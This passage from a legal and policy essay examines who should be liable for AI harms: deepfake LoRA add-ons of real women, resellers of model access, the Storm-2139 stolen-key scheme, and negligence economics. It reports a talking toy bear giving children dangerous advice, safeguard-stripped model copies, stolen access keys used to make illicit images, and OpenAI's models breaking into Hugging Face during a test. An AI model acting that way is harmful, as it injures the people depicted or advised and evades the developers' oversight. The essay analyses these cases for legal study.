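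Most add-ons are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations). Training a LoRA takes few resources because it leaves the base model's weights unchanged and stores the new weights in a small separate file. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that about 20 photos and 15 minutes on a home computer can be enough to train one.

Some sites also pay for add-ons. Civitai pays some creators from a shared pool under its *Creator Program v2 ToS*, and its users can post "bounties" for work they want done. For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 2,984 were for a LoRA and 323 were for a likeness of a real person, who was a woman in 289 cases. Bounties for adult content of any kind paid $6 on average.

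To fine-tune a model through a developer's own API, a customer sends the training pictures to the developer, which trains the model and keeps the weights. Unlike a developer whose weights have been downloaded, this developer can reject a folder of 20 photos of the same woman, test the finished model, record what people do with it and close the account after a complaint.

Keeping weights private has drawbacks too. Ramakrishnan points out that outside researchers often need the weights to study how a model works, and that open release may stop a few companies from controlling the most advanced AI. As a compromise, a developer can give the weights only to researchers and companies it trusts.

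### Counting models of real people

Hawkins and his co-authors first collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. One account had uploaded 975 of them. Not everyone depicted was famous; at least one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers then labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand, leaving out those that people rarely downloaded. Just over 2,000 were meant to depict real people, 96% of them women. About nine in ten of these models were on Civitai and the rest on Hugging Face.

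The study measures the supply of these tools better than the harm they do. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no pictures, so they can't say how many of the 14.9 million downloads led to a sexual image. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and 0.2% had "nude". Those figures may be too low, because Civitai already prohibited sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders good reason to leave such tags off. The study also misses anything shared privately, and some models may appear on both sites.

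A more recent study, *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), searched eight sites for image models whose descriptions advertised uses that the sites' own policies restrict. It found 23,947, of which only 935 were for likenesses of real people. The others included models for violent content and copyright infringement, so this count is not comparable with the earlier one. It also doesn't show that likeness models have become rare, because the researchers searched by keyword and Civitai had banned likenesses a year before the count ended.

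### What the sites allow now

On May 22, 2025, Civitai announced a ban on all models and images based on real people, famous or not, including images suitable for children (*Policy Update*, 2025). The company said it needed the change to continue talks with payment companies, and also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* describes growing pressure from payment processors. The threat of losing card payments therefore seems to have influenced the decision at least as much as the threat of liability.

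A ban can be hard to enforce. Civitai banned bounties for content depicting real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found some on the site when they wrote up their study.

Hugging Face's rules are less clear. Its policy prohibits sexual content "created without explicit consent", according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. That wording may not cover a model that learned a woman's face from ordinary photos, because the model is not itself an image and can also make ordinary portraits. After Civitai's ban, users moved more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) treats these models as violations of the policy, but 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* says the policy does not explicitly forbid models of real people.

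Hugging Face also runs apps that users have built from these models. For AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), researchers gave nine of the site's most popular image-editing apps an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for a topless version. Seven produced one. In August the group reported that it had built a prototype to find such apps automatically, which makes it harder for a site to argue that it has no practical way to check. A letter posted by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asks Hugging Face what review such apps went through before they became public, and calls the harm foreseeable.

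Deleting a model from one site often doesn't remove it from circulation. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined models that people on the forum 4chan shared for undressing women. Nearly all the links led to one archive site, and 63% of the models there had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available. Wang and colleagues found that the figure was about 12% in their much broader group of models. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in sharing on 4chan about two months after Civitai's ban, and suggests some of the trade may have moved there.

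### Laws and lawsuits on "nudify" tools

The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove nonconsensual sexual images within 48 hours of a notice, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The duty doesn't clearly apply to a model add-on, because the add-on is a file of numbers and contains no images. After a victim has images taken down, someone could use the same file to make new ones the next day.

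In early August 2026, Steptoe still listed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who make or spread sexual deepfakes, as having passed only the Senate. A California law, AB 621, goes further. Since January 2026, it has let people depicted in a sexual deepfake sue anyone who knowingly facilitated or recklessly aided its creation and disclosure. This is close to enabling under the proposed rule, but it also requires knowledge or recklessness.

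Other laws, such as Minnesota's ban, restrict the tools themselves. In July 2026 the EU and the UK were moving towards bans on nudify apps, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Such bans suit an app with one obvious purpose much better than they suit a general image model or an add-on that only reproduces a particular person's face.

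The best-known lawsuits also concern finished services. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in 2024, and a New Jersey teenager sued the company behind the app ClothOff in 2025. In the Grok cases, one corporate group developed the model, ran it and owned the network where the pictures appeared. A suit over a marketplace add-on would involve a different defendant for each role.

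### An add-on for one woman

Suppose a man posts a $6 bounty on a model marketplace for an add-on that can reproduce the face of a nurse he used to work with. Another user trains one on photos from her Instagram account and uploads it, and the site pays that user the bounty. The man runs the add-on with an open base model at home, makes a sexual picture of her and emails it to her hospital.

Parts of this story have happened. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* described at least one bounty for deepfakes of a person with no significant public presence online. Wang and colleagues found 16 models whose descriptions listed a particular person's social media as the source of the training pictures.

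The base model clearly enabled the harm, since the man couldn't have made a convincing picture without it. If making the picture already harms the nurse, the model also performed the step that turns output into harm, on his orders. The base developer can't easily argue that the model was no longer its own, because a LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged. If either performing or enabling is enough for liability, the base developer is liable.

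| Party | Part in the harm | Proposed rule, if enabling is enough | Other possible grounds for liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Supplied the general ability to make pictures | Liable | Negligence, if reasonable care before release would have prevented the harm |
| Add-on author | Chose to train on her face | Liable only if the add-on counts as an AI system of its own | Knowingly helping the man |
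| Site | Hosted the add-on and paid for it | Not covered | Encouraging the request, or ignoring a complaint |
| User | Made the picture and sent it | Not covered | Directly responsible for the harm |

The rule therefore applies most clearly to the party that knew least about the nurse. A drafter could extend the rule to authors and sites, but US sites would probably claim immunity for hosting a file that someone else made. That defence is weaker when the site runs the model itself, as Civitai does with its online image generator, because the site's own service makes the picture.

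The author may also say that he intended nothing sexual. This is plausible more often than one might expect, since only 24 of the 323 likeness bounties in the study by Ghosh and colleagues were openly for adult content. But an author who accepts a stranger's request for a model of a private woman's face, with no sign that she agreed, has an obvious reason to ask how it will be used.

The best argument for suing the base developer is that it is a company the nurse can locate, while she may never learn who made the add-on. Anonymous users wrote 93.2% of the posts targeting private individuals that *It Takes a Forum* examined. But requiring the site to verify consent before it hosts a likeness, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest, would do more for her than a payment from a developer that had no way to stop the man.

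### A general add-on that someone misuses

Suppose the man also uses a second add-on, which makes skin and lighting look more realistic. Thousands of portrait artists use it, and its author has never heard of the nurse. It makes the fake more convincing, so it probably makes the harm easier. A rule that imposes liability for any help would treat this author much like the person who trained a model on the nurse's face.

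The code-sharing site GitHub has a better way to tell them apart. Under its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, reviewers consider how a project's makers have configured and marketed it, what the documentation says, which sites it links to and what support users get. The skin add-on would pass unless, for example, its author answered questions about making pictures of particular women. A court could consider the same evidence when deciding what an author knew.

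One could also try to measure how much an add-on contributes. Wang and colleagues gave the same harmful requests to base models and to add-ons advertised for harmful uses, and had an AI model score the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Base models averaged 3.07, while the add-ons averaged 3.42 on the kind of content they were made for, and 3.49 when the researchers included the trigger words their creators recommended.

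A victim's lawyer could use the small difference to argue that the base developer supplied most of the ability. But the scores don't measure whether a picture looks like a particular person. For the nurse, that resemblance matters most, and the likeness add-on supplied it.

### A base model without its safeguards

In a third case, the developer trains its image model to refuse to make sexual pictures of real people. A stranger publishes a copy with the safeguards removed, and the man uses that copy.

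The developer's obvious defence is that the stranger acted deliberately and broke the chain of causation. In California, it would have to show, among other things, that this was a highly unusual response to the release. That would be difficult when anyone can browse marketplaces of altered models. The developer has a stronger defence on the question of care, because a court would ask what it could reasonably have done before the release. Hawkins and colleagues suggest removing more sexual images from the training data and building stronger filters, though they warn that easy fine-tuning limits how much either can achieve.

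A developer that removed explicit images and tested how easily others could undo its safeguards before publishing the weights has a good defence, but one that trained on explicit images and added a flimsy filter does not. Under the sufficient-ground version of the proposed rule, both the careful and the careless developer would have to pay the nurse if the altered copy still counts as the developer's system. If it doesn't, neither would be liable under the rule, and the careless developer would benefit from the stranger's changes.

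A developer keeps some influence after it releases a model. In July 2025 Stability AI began to prohibit sexually explicit uses of its models, and Civitai withdrew the company's core models from its online generator (Civitai, *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025). The new policy could do little about copies already on people's own computers, which a developer can't recall. It would be reasonable to expect a developer to enforce its licence against commercial sites, and to learn from past misuse before it releases its next model.

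### The careless university

Ramakrishnan gives an example of harm from a well-intentioned modification. Under a commercial agreement, a developer gives a university the weights of its newest model. The university carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He writes that the university may properly be liable, but he finds it hard to believe that any court would also hold the developer liable unless the developer had reason to suspect that the university would be careless.

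His first reason is that strict liability would discourage developers from sharing models for valuable work. Suppose the developer would earn $200,000 from the agreement and expects the university's mistakes to cost patients $500,000. Better diagnoses would be worth $5 million to other patients, so the project is worth doing. But a developer that had to pay for every mistake would refuse, because it would expect to lose $300,000.

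Ramakrishnan's second reason concerns insurance. The maker of a model that only reads X-rays can anticipate most of the ways a customer might alter it. A general-purpose model has far too many possible uses for its developer to do the same, so the developer can't easily estimate the risk or insure against it. Courts had a similar worry about making manufacturers of non-defective components pay for faults in other companies' products.

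Both arguments are weaker for the university than for an anonymous downloader. The developer knows who the university is and what it plans to do, so their contract could set a higher price or require the university to cover any claims. A developer that gives its weights away has no such contract and earns nothing from the download itself, so even a small expected liability could outweigh what it gains from the release.

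But strict liability seems too broad in the university's case. The patient already has a defendant she can find and that can probably pay, so suing the developer would add little to her compensation. The developer also couldn't have prevented the mistake without supervising the university's work.

Ramakrishnan's exception matters more on the image marketplaces. In December 2024, 44.3% of the Flux LoRAs that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Civitai depicted real people. A base developer that reads this has reason to take more care with its next release, though no reason to suspect any particular author. Negligence law can require that care without making the developer liable for the university's mistake.

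### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act also raises the question of when someone who modifies a model takes over its developer's responsibilities. The Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The threshold is indicative, and the Commission expected few modifiers to meet it.

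If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, for example, the modifier would need to use more than 10²⁴. If the modifier can't know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². Fifteen minutes of training on a good home graphics card takes about 10¹⁷ operations, so the nurse's add-on falls short of that threshold by a factor of about 300,000. The careless university would almost certainly fall short too.

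The test determines who must write the documents and answer to regulators, and a modifier's duties normally cover only the modification. It would be an absurd way to decide who should compensate the nurse or the misdiagnosed patient, but it isn't meant for that. A company can be liable under national law even if it stays below the threshold, and crossing it doesn't by itself make a company owe anyone damages.

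The computing power used to modify a model would be a poor guide to liability, because a tiny change can make a model dangerous and a huge one can make it safer. The "substantial modification" test in the EU's product liability directive is more suitable because it depends on how a change affects the product's risks. Under that test, a company that sold a small add-on could be liable as a manufacturer even if the AI Act did not treat it as a provider.

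## Resale of model access

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can cut off a customer at any time, but it may not know who is using the model, because many people reach the model through a business that resells access. In the pharmacy story, the pharmacy chain bought its access from a reseller. The developer could see dosing questions arriving from the reseller's account, but only the reseller knew they came from a pharmacy.

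### Four ways to sell another company's model

Cloud platforms sell access to models under licence from the developer. Businesses use Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for example, to build OpenAI's technology into their own applications, as teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* explains. Microsoft runs the service, so OpenAI may see little of what Azure customers do with it.

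Routing services let customers use many companies' models through a single connection, sending each request to the model the customer picks. In August 2026, the routing service OpenRouter was processing more than 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day from over 400 models (OpenRouter, 2026). A developer can read the requests a router sends it, but they all come from the router's account.

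Other companies build a developer's model into their own branded products, such as toys or tutoring apps, and the developer may not know what those products are. In November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring customers to register their applications, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). It has since relied on automated and manual monitoring.

Unauthorised resellers use shared, fake or stolen accounts. In one Beijing office building, about six of the 30 or so tenants sell access to Claude, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) reports that such resellers advertise openly on sites like Taobao, take payment in yuan and forward customers' requests through accounts registered abroad. Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic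 до $2,3 млрд* (2026) puts Anthropic's income from grey-market buyers at up to $2.3 billion and describes middlemen who constantly seek replacements for blocked accounts.

| Arrangement | Who usually runs the model | What the developer can see | Who knows the end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | The platform | Possibly no individual requests | The platform's customer |
| Routing service | The developer | Requests from the router's account | The router or its customer |
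| Branded product | The developer | Requests from the brand's account | The brand |
| Unauthorised resale | The developer or a cloud platform | Requests under a false or stolen name | The reseller, if anyone |

Except on cloud platforms, the developer's own servers usually produce the output that leads to the harm. The proposed rule therefore seems to apply easily, because the developer can hardly argue that the model is no longer its system, as it might if someone had downloaded and altered a copy.

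A developer can't tell who is making a request just by running the model. A request to reword a letter demanding payment looks the same whether it comes from a landlord or a fraudster, but a reseller that has already received three complaints about the fraudster can tell the difference.

Developers have a partial solution. In *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, OpenAI asks customers to send a code for each user, computed from a username or email address. Each person's code stays the same but doesn't show who they are. Vercel's *Safety identifiers* explains how customers of its routing service can attach the code to each request. OpenAI can then block one person without cutting off a customer's other users. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the block works only if the customer also stops that person from opening a new account. The page describes blocks for suspicious requests about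 biology and chemistry, so these blocks may not stop a fraudster.

### Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that strangers were making illicit content with its Azure customers' API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying account. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December. It calls the group Storm-2139.

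The group worked much like an ordinary software business. Information Security Buzz describes creators who developed the tools, providers who distributed them and users who made the images. According to the complaint, as summarised in Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, some were nonconsensual intimate images of celebrities.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four alleged developers of the tools, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A court had already let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. According to its amended complaint, Microsoft identified the defendants through its own investigation and through discovery, the court process for obtaining evidence. Few of the people in the pictures could afford to do the same, and Microsoft sued to stop the group, not to compensate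 the people pictured.

If one of the celebrities sued under the proposed rule, OpenAI would be liable as the developer because it trained DALL-E, the image model involved. The rule would ignore two parties that were better placed to prevent the harm. Microsoft sold the access, ran the model and noticed the misuse. Its customers carelessly left their access keys on public websites, much like Rabin's driver who leaves the keys in a car.

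A drafter could instead apply the rule to whoever runs the model. That would move liability to Microsoft in this case, but it would still leave out the customers who exposed the keys.

### The talking bear

Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On November 13, 2025, the US consumer group PIRG reported that in tests the bear had discussed sexual topics and explained how to find knives and how to find and light matches, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. The researchers had brought up "kink" first, but the bear then asked about the user's own preferences.

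OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). After the suspension, AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, FoloToy's talking bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

No child was hurt when PIRG tested the toy bear. But suppose a child had followed the bear's advice on matches and burned herself. If enabling the harmful step is enough for liability, the developer of whichever model the bear was using at the time would have to pay. The rule would not cover FoloToy, which chose to put a general-purpose chatbot in a toy, though the child's parents could sue FoloToy for negligence or over a defective product.

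In a negligence case, OpenAI's liability would depend heavily on when the accident happened, while under the proposed rule the date would make no difference. If the accident happened before PIRG's report, the parents would have to show that OpenAI should have noticed that a children's toy was sending it these conversations. If it happened after the report, OpenAI would plainly have known, and a court would ask how quickly it reacted.

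### Checking the resellers

OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their access rules in November 2026. Since November 20, OpenAI has required prior approval for any service that lets third parties use its models directly, such as a router. An app that uses a model to power its own features does not need approval, so a toymaker like FoloToy does not have to apply.

Approved services must meet OpenAI's safeguard standards, investigate suspected misuse and coordinate enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) explains that someone banned from one service should not be able to carry on at another.

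Since November 12, Anthropic's policy has explicitly barred companies that are based in an unsupported region, or controlled by people or organisations there, even if they use Claude from somewhere else (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access*, 2026). Anthropic was already closing accounts after reports that Chinese firms, including ByteDance, had accessed Claude through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. The ownership rule does little to catch fraudsters in supported regions, such as Ohio.

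Developers can check customers more closely when a model is riskier. OpenAI controls access to some of its cybersecurity capabilities through a scheme called Trusted Access. The scheme's documentation tells customers to keep logs and hold high-risk changes for human approval. But the scheme doesn't configure customers' tools or limit the work they take on, so a customer can pass the check and still be careless.

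All of these checks produce evidence that either side can use. If OpenAI approves a router, it can cite its review of the router's safeguards as proof of care, but a victim can ask why it approved a router with obvious gaps. OpenAI would also struggle to deny watching what customers do, because it now monitors its models across most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

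### What contracts can and can't do

Contracts extend many of the developer's rules to customers and their users. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers to let their own users break the law or OpenAI's policies. The policy tracker ConductAtlas quotes similar clauses from Cohere, which may monitor how customers use its API, and the translation company DeepL, which makes each customer solely responsible for its own application. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's terms for individuals also make users liable for transactions that their agents carry out.

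An indemnity goes further, because one company promises to cover another's losses if an outsider sues. Under its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI promises to cover API customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless, for example, the customer should have known about the infringement. Because this promise is about intellectual property, it could help a toymaker whose bear sings a copyrighted song, but not one whose bear teaches a child to light matches.

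The reseller in the pharmacy story might instead have agreed to cover the developer for any claim that the reseller's customers cause. If the patient sues the developer under the sufficient-ground version of the rule and wins $1 million, the developer pays her and then recovers the $1 million from the reseller, which may have a similar promise from the pharmacy chain. If every company can pay, the contracts determine which one finally bears the loss, whichever one the rule leads the patient to sue.

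Such a contract doesn't bind the patient, because she never agreed to it. If two companies could sign away a stranger's right to sue, they would have reason to do so in every contract. A user who has accepted the developer's terms is in a weaker position, at least in the United States. But under Article 15 of the EU's product liability directive, a manufacturer can't limit its liability to an injured person by contract.

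The contract may still affect the patient's case as evidence. OpenAI's current policy prohibits automating high-stakes medical actions without human review, which is what the technician's agent did. A developer with such a policy would cite it as evidence of care. But as in the Raines' case, the ban also suggests that the developer expected such use. The patient would ask what the developer did to enforce the ban on a reseller whose customers were sending dosing questions all day.

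### Three awkward resellers

Suppose a developer's model ends every answer about methotrexate with a warning that arthritis patients take it weekly, and a reseller's software deletes the warning because customers find it annoying. A patient then takes the drug daily and overdoses. If enabling the harmful step is enough to make a developer liable, the developer is liable for the overdose, but the rule doesn't cover the reseller, which caused the problem.

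Negligence law handles this better. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about a company that supplied asbestos to a manufacturer, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn users by warning the buyer, if it reasonably relies on the buyer to pass the warning on. Courts consider how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to do so and whether the supplier could warn users directly. The developer here tried to warn users directly. The patient would have to show that the developer should have noticed the deletion, perhaps by buying access from the reseller and comparing the answers, which would cost almost nothing.

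Some resellers may also replace the model. Huxiu cites an audit of unofficial services in which performance was up to 47% below the official API's and about 46% of model identity checks failed. A patient who bought "GPT" from such a service might not be able to prove that OpenAI's system was involved in her overdose. OpenAI's records could help settle the question if the reseller's account can be identified.

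Cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun founded the reseller b.ai, which has more than 2 million users. They log in through a blockchain and can pay anonymously. Huxiu expects OpenAI's approval rule to force b.ai to change substantially or stop offering OpenAI's models.

If an anonymous customer of a service like this defrauds someone, the victim can sue only the companies that provided access to the model. A safety identifier might let the developer block the fraudster, but it doesn't tell the victim who the fraudster is. The proposed rule helps most in this situation because the victim, like the nurse, can at least find the developer. But the rule would give the same result if the reseller had kept perfect records, and the victim would then need it much less.

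A law could make developers liable for harm caused by an approved reseller's customers only when the reseller can't identify them. Developers would then have a strong reason to require resellers to keep customer records. Honest people who want privacy, such as someone asking about an illness, would lose some of it.

Suppose a two-person reseller sells dosing advice directly to patients. It has $20,000 in the bank, no insurance, and a record of ignoring complaints about daily methotrexate. An injured patient can easily prove the reseller's negligence, but she collects only $20,000 of her $1 million in damages. If the developer was careful and didn't know about the complaints, she can recover nothing more under negligence law. Under the sufficient-ground version, the developer pays the full $1 million, and its indemnity from the reseller is worth at most $20,000.

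Making the developer pay seems fairer when it approved the reseller, since it could have required insurance or a deposit first. A developer never chose an unauthorised reseller and may have spent months closing that company's accounts, so its liability would seem to result more from bad luck than from its own decisions.

### Negligent entrustment

Section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts sets out the test for negligent entrustment. A supplier is liable for resulting injuries if it knows or has reason to know that the recipient is likely to use the thing in an unreasonably dangerous way.

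A Missouri case shows how much the supplier's knowledge matters. In 2012 Janet Delana phoned a gun shop and begged it not to sell a gun to her daughter, who was severely mentally ill. Two days later the shop sold the daughter a gun, and within hours she had killed her father. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), Missouri's highest court allowed the negligent entrustment claim to proceed. Without the phone call, the shop would have had a much better defence. Under a rule like the proposed one, the shop's liability would not depend on the call.

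For AI, the recipient can be the reseller or the end user, because section 390 also covers things supplied through a third person. A developer resembles the gun shop if it keeps serving a reseller after learning that the reseller sells to fraudsters, but not if it serves an apparently respectable router that has a criminal among its millions of users. Unlike the gun shop, the developer supplies the model again with every request, so it can stop as soon as it learns something alarming.

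The wording of the knowledge test matters when resellers hide their customers. "Reason to know" covers what a reasonable person would infer from the facts they already have, without requiring them to investigate. A developer could therefore benefit from dealing with a reseller that tells it nothing. Other versions are stricter. Under the federal statute on gun makers' liability, for example, the test is whether the seller "reasonably should know" how the buyer is likely to use the weapon. A court that applied this wording to AI could ask why a developer accepted anonymous customers for a model that is good at hacking, without expecting developers to check who uses a translation model.

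The doctrine developed around physical objects such as cars and guns, and a court might hold that answering requests on a server isn't handing anything over. It also fits stolen access badly, because neither Microsoft nor its customers entrusted anything to Storm-2139. In either situation, a victim could instead claim ordinary negligence, arguing that the company failed to guard the access properly or to react when it saw signs of misuse.

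## The case for the rule and the incentives it creates

The proposed rule helps a victim most when the developer is the only defendant she can find or collect from, as with the two-person reseller. Most victims have other people to sue, so supporters of the rule need a more general argument:

1. Liability for harm should fall on whoever controls the step that turned an AI output into damage.
2. A developer whose system performs or enables that step controls it.
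3. The developer can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else, or is the only party that can pay for it.
4. Therefore the developer should pay.

### Control over the harmful step

Tort law already links liability to control in some cases. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Both activities already carry strict liability, and both expose neighbours to a risk they had no say in.

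Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, adds an economic reason. Customers harmed by a bad AI system can go to a competitor, which gives the company some incentive to improve it. A stranger whose identity an agent steals can't do that, because she was never a customer. If the company doesn't have to compensate her, it earns the revenue from the agent while she bears part of the loss, and it will probably spend too little on protecting people like her.

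But several companies usually share control over an AI system. In the methotrexate case, either the developer or the pharmacy chain could have prevented the overdose. A rule that bases liability on control over a single step excuses whoever controlled the other steps, even if everyone agrees which event counts as that step. The premise better supports holding each company liable for what it controlled, which is roughly what negligence law does.

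Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, denies that supplying a technology amounts to controlling its use. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, written against California's SB 1047, he argues that regulators should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. His example is the electric motor, a technology that becomes an application when somebody builds it into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* quotes his prediction that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors "so tiny as to be useless for most applications". On this view, the methotrexate patient should sue the health-software firm and the pharmacy chain, which turned a general model into a dosing tool.

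The analogy fits the translation model and the coding tutor well. It fits less well when a developer can do things that a motor maker can't, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or closing a user's account. Sometimes no separate company makes the application. ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test. Ng's principle would presumably make OpenAI liable in both cases, as the company that applied the technology. The principle works less well for a base model that is too dangerous to release for any application, such as one that gives novices expert help with biological weapons.

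Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, puts much more responsibility on developers. In one example, an agent that runs a home turns on the electric stove while the resident is asleep and starts a fire. Abungu argues that developers shouldn't escape liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen such harm, because they make "abstraction choices" that leave their agents unpredictable: they often prefer accurate and efficient designs to ones that people can interpret and predict, and they choose to let agents act without supervision.

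This argument supports the premise about control, but Abungu doesn't conclude that the developer should automatically pay. The proposal covers only personal injuries from highly autonomous agents and mainly changes how courts decide whether the developer owed a duty. In states where duty depends on foreseeability, it would be enough that a broad category of harm was foreseeable, such as injury from a malfunction. The developer couldn't have the case dismissed just because nobody had foreseen an agent turning on a stove at night, but the resident would still have to prove carelessness and proximate cause.

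Abungu may exaggerate how much choice developers have. If no interpretable design performs nearly as well, the developer could choose only between an opaque agent and none. Still, the developer chose to release the agent and let it operate dangerous appliances. A jury would examine those choices when deciding whether the developer was careless, so Abungu's argument is a good reason to let the resident's case reach a jury.

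### The cheapest way to prevent harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested that whoever could have avoided an accident at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", should pay for it. That is often the developer, which can correct an error once for all its customers. Weil argues that AI companies are best placed to find precautions such as changes to a system's architecture or more thorough testing.

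But the cheapest cost avoider varies with the use and the error. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue thinks that when financial or legal AI gives careless advice, it may be either the developer or the human adviser. In the methotrexate case, it is probably whoever supplies the pharmacy's ordering software, because blocking orders for daily doses of one drug is easier than making a general-purpose model reliable about every drug.

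Looking for a single cheapest cost avoider can also be a mistake, because it may be worth having two companies take precautions. Suppose an AI ordering tool will cause patients an expected loss of $10 million without precautions. The developer can cut the loss to $4 million by adding a safeguard for $2 million. The deployer can cut it to $5 million by having staff review the orders for $1 million. Both precautions together cut the loss to $2 million, so the total cost, including the precautions, is $5 million, compared with $6 million if only one company acts.

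| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Developer's safeguard | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| Deployer's review | $1 million | $5 million | $6 million |
| Both | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |

Suppose that only the party performing the conversion step is liable for harm. If the agent submits the orders, the developer is liable, so it adds the safeguard and reduces its expected costs from $10 million to $6 million. The deployer isn't liable, so it skips the review and saves $1 million. If the deployer's employee makes the final click instead, the deployer reviews the orders and the developer skips the safeguard. Either way, the total expected cost is $6 million, which is $1 million more than it needs to be.

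The result is worse if the developer leaves the final click to a deployer with no assets or insurance. The deployer can't pay a judgment, so it has no financial reason to spend $1 million on avoiding one, and the developer has no reason to add the safeguard because it isn't liable. The total is then $10 million, and the patients bear all of it.

Negligence law can produce the best result because it can require reasonable care of both companies. Under Judge Learned Hand's well-known 1947 test, a company is careless if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. The developer's safeguard costs $2 million and, if the deployer reviews the orders, cuts the loss from $5 million to $2 million. The deployer's review costs $1 million and, if the developer has added the safeguard, cuts the loss by $2 million. Each precaution costs less than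 the loss it prevents, so reasonable care requires both.

Both companies would also rather comply. If the developer alone skipped its safeguard, it would save $2 million but face at least $3 million in expected liability, even if it paid only for accidents the safeguard would have prevented. If the deployer alone skipped the review, it would save $1 million but face at least $2 million in expected liability. When both comply, the total is $5 million.

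Patients still bear the remaining $2 million in harm, because nobody was careless. A different rule could compensate them without raising the total cost. The developer would pay for any harm unless the deployer failed to review the orders, in which case the deployer would pay. The deployer would review the orders to avoid liability, and the developer would add the safeguard because $2 million for the safeguard plus $2 million in damages is less than the $5 million it would otherwise pay. The sufficient-ground version can therefore work as well as negligence in this example, and leave patients better off, if the deployer remains liable for its own carelessness.

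A contract could also help. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would gain by paying the deployer $1 million for a review that saves the developer $2 million. But the developer would need a way to check that the deployer's staff read the orders.

### When nobody can see how careful the others are

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, built an economic model of this problem. An expert, such as a surgeon, uses an AI system's recommendation to decide whether to do something risky. With probability *ρ*, the AI has sound information and gives the right answer. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its answer is no better than a coin toss. The chance that the recommendation is right is therefore

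> *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/2 = (1 + *ρ*)/2.

The developer can spend money to increase *ρ*, but the expert can't observe how much it spends. The expert can pay to check the recommendation, but checking catches only some hallucinations.

If the expert is liable for harm, she has the right incentives to check the AI's output and choose what to do, but the developer has no reason to improve the AI's accuracy. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert has less reason to check. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the expert liable can be better only if it leads her to check the AI's output.

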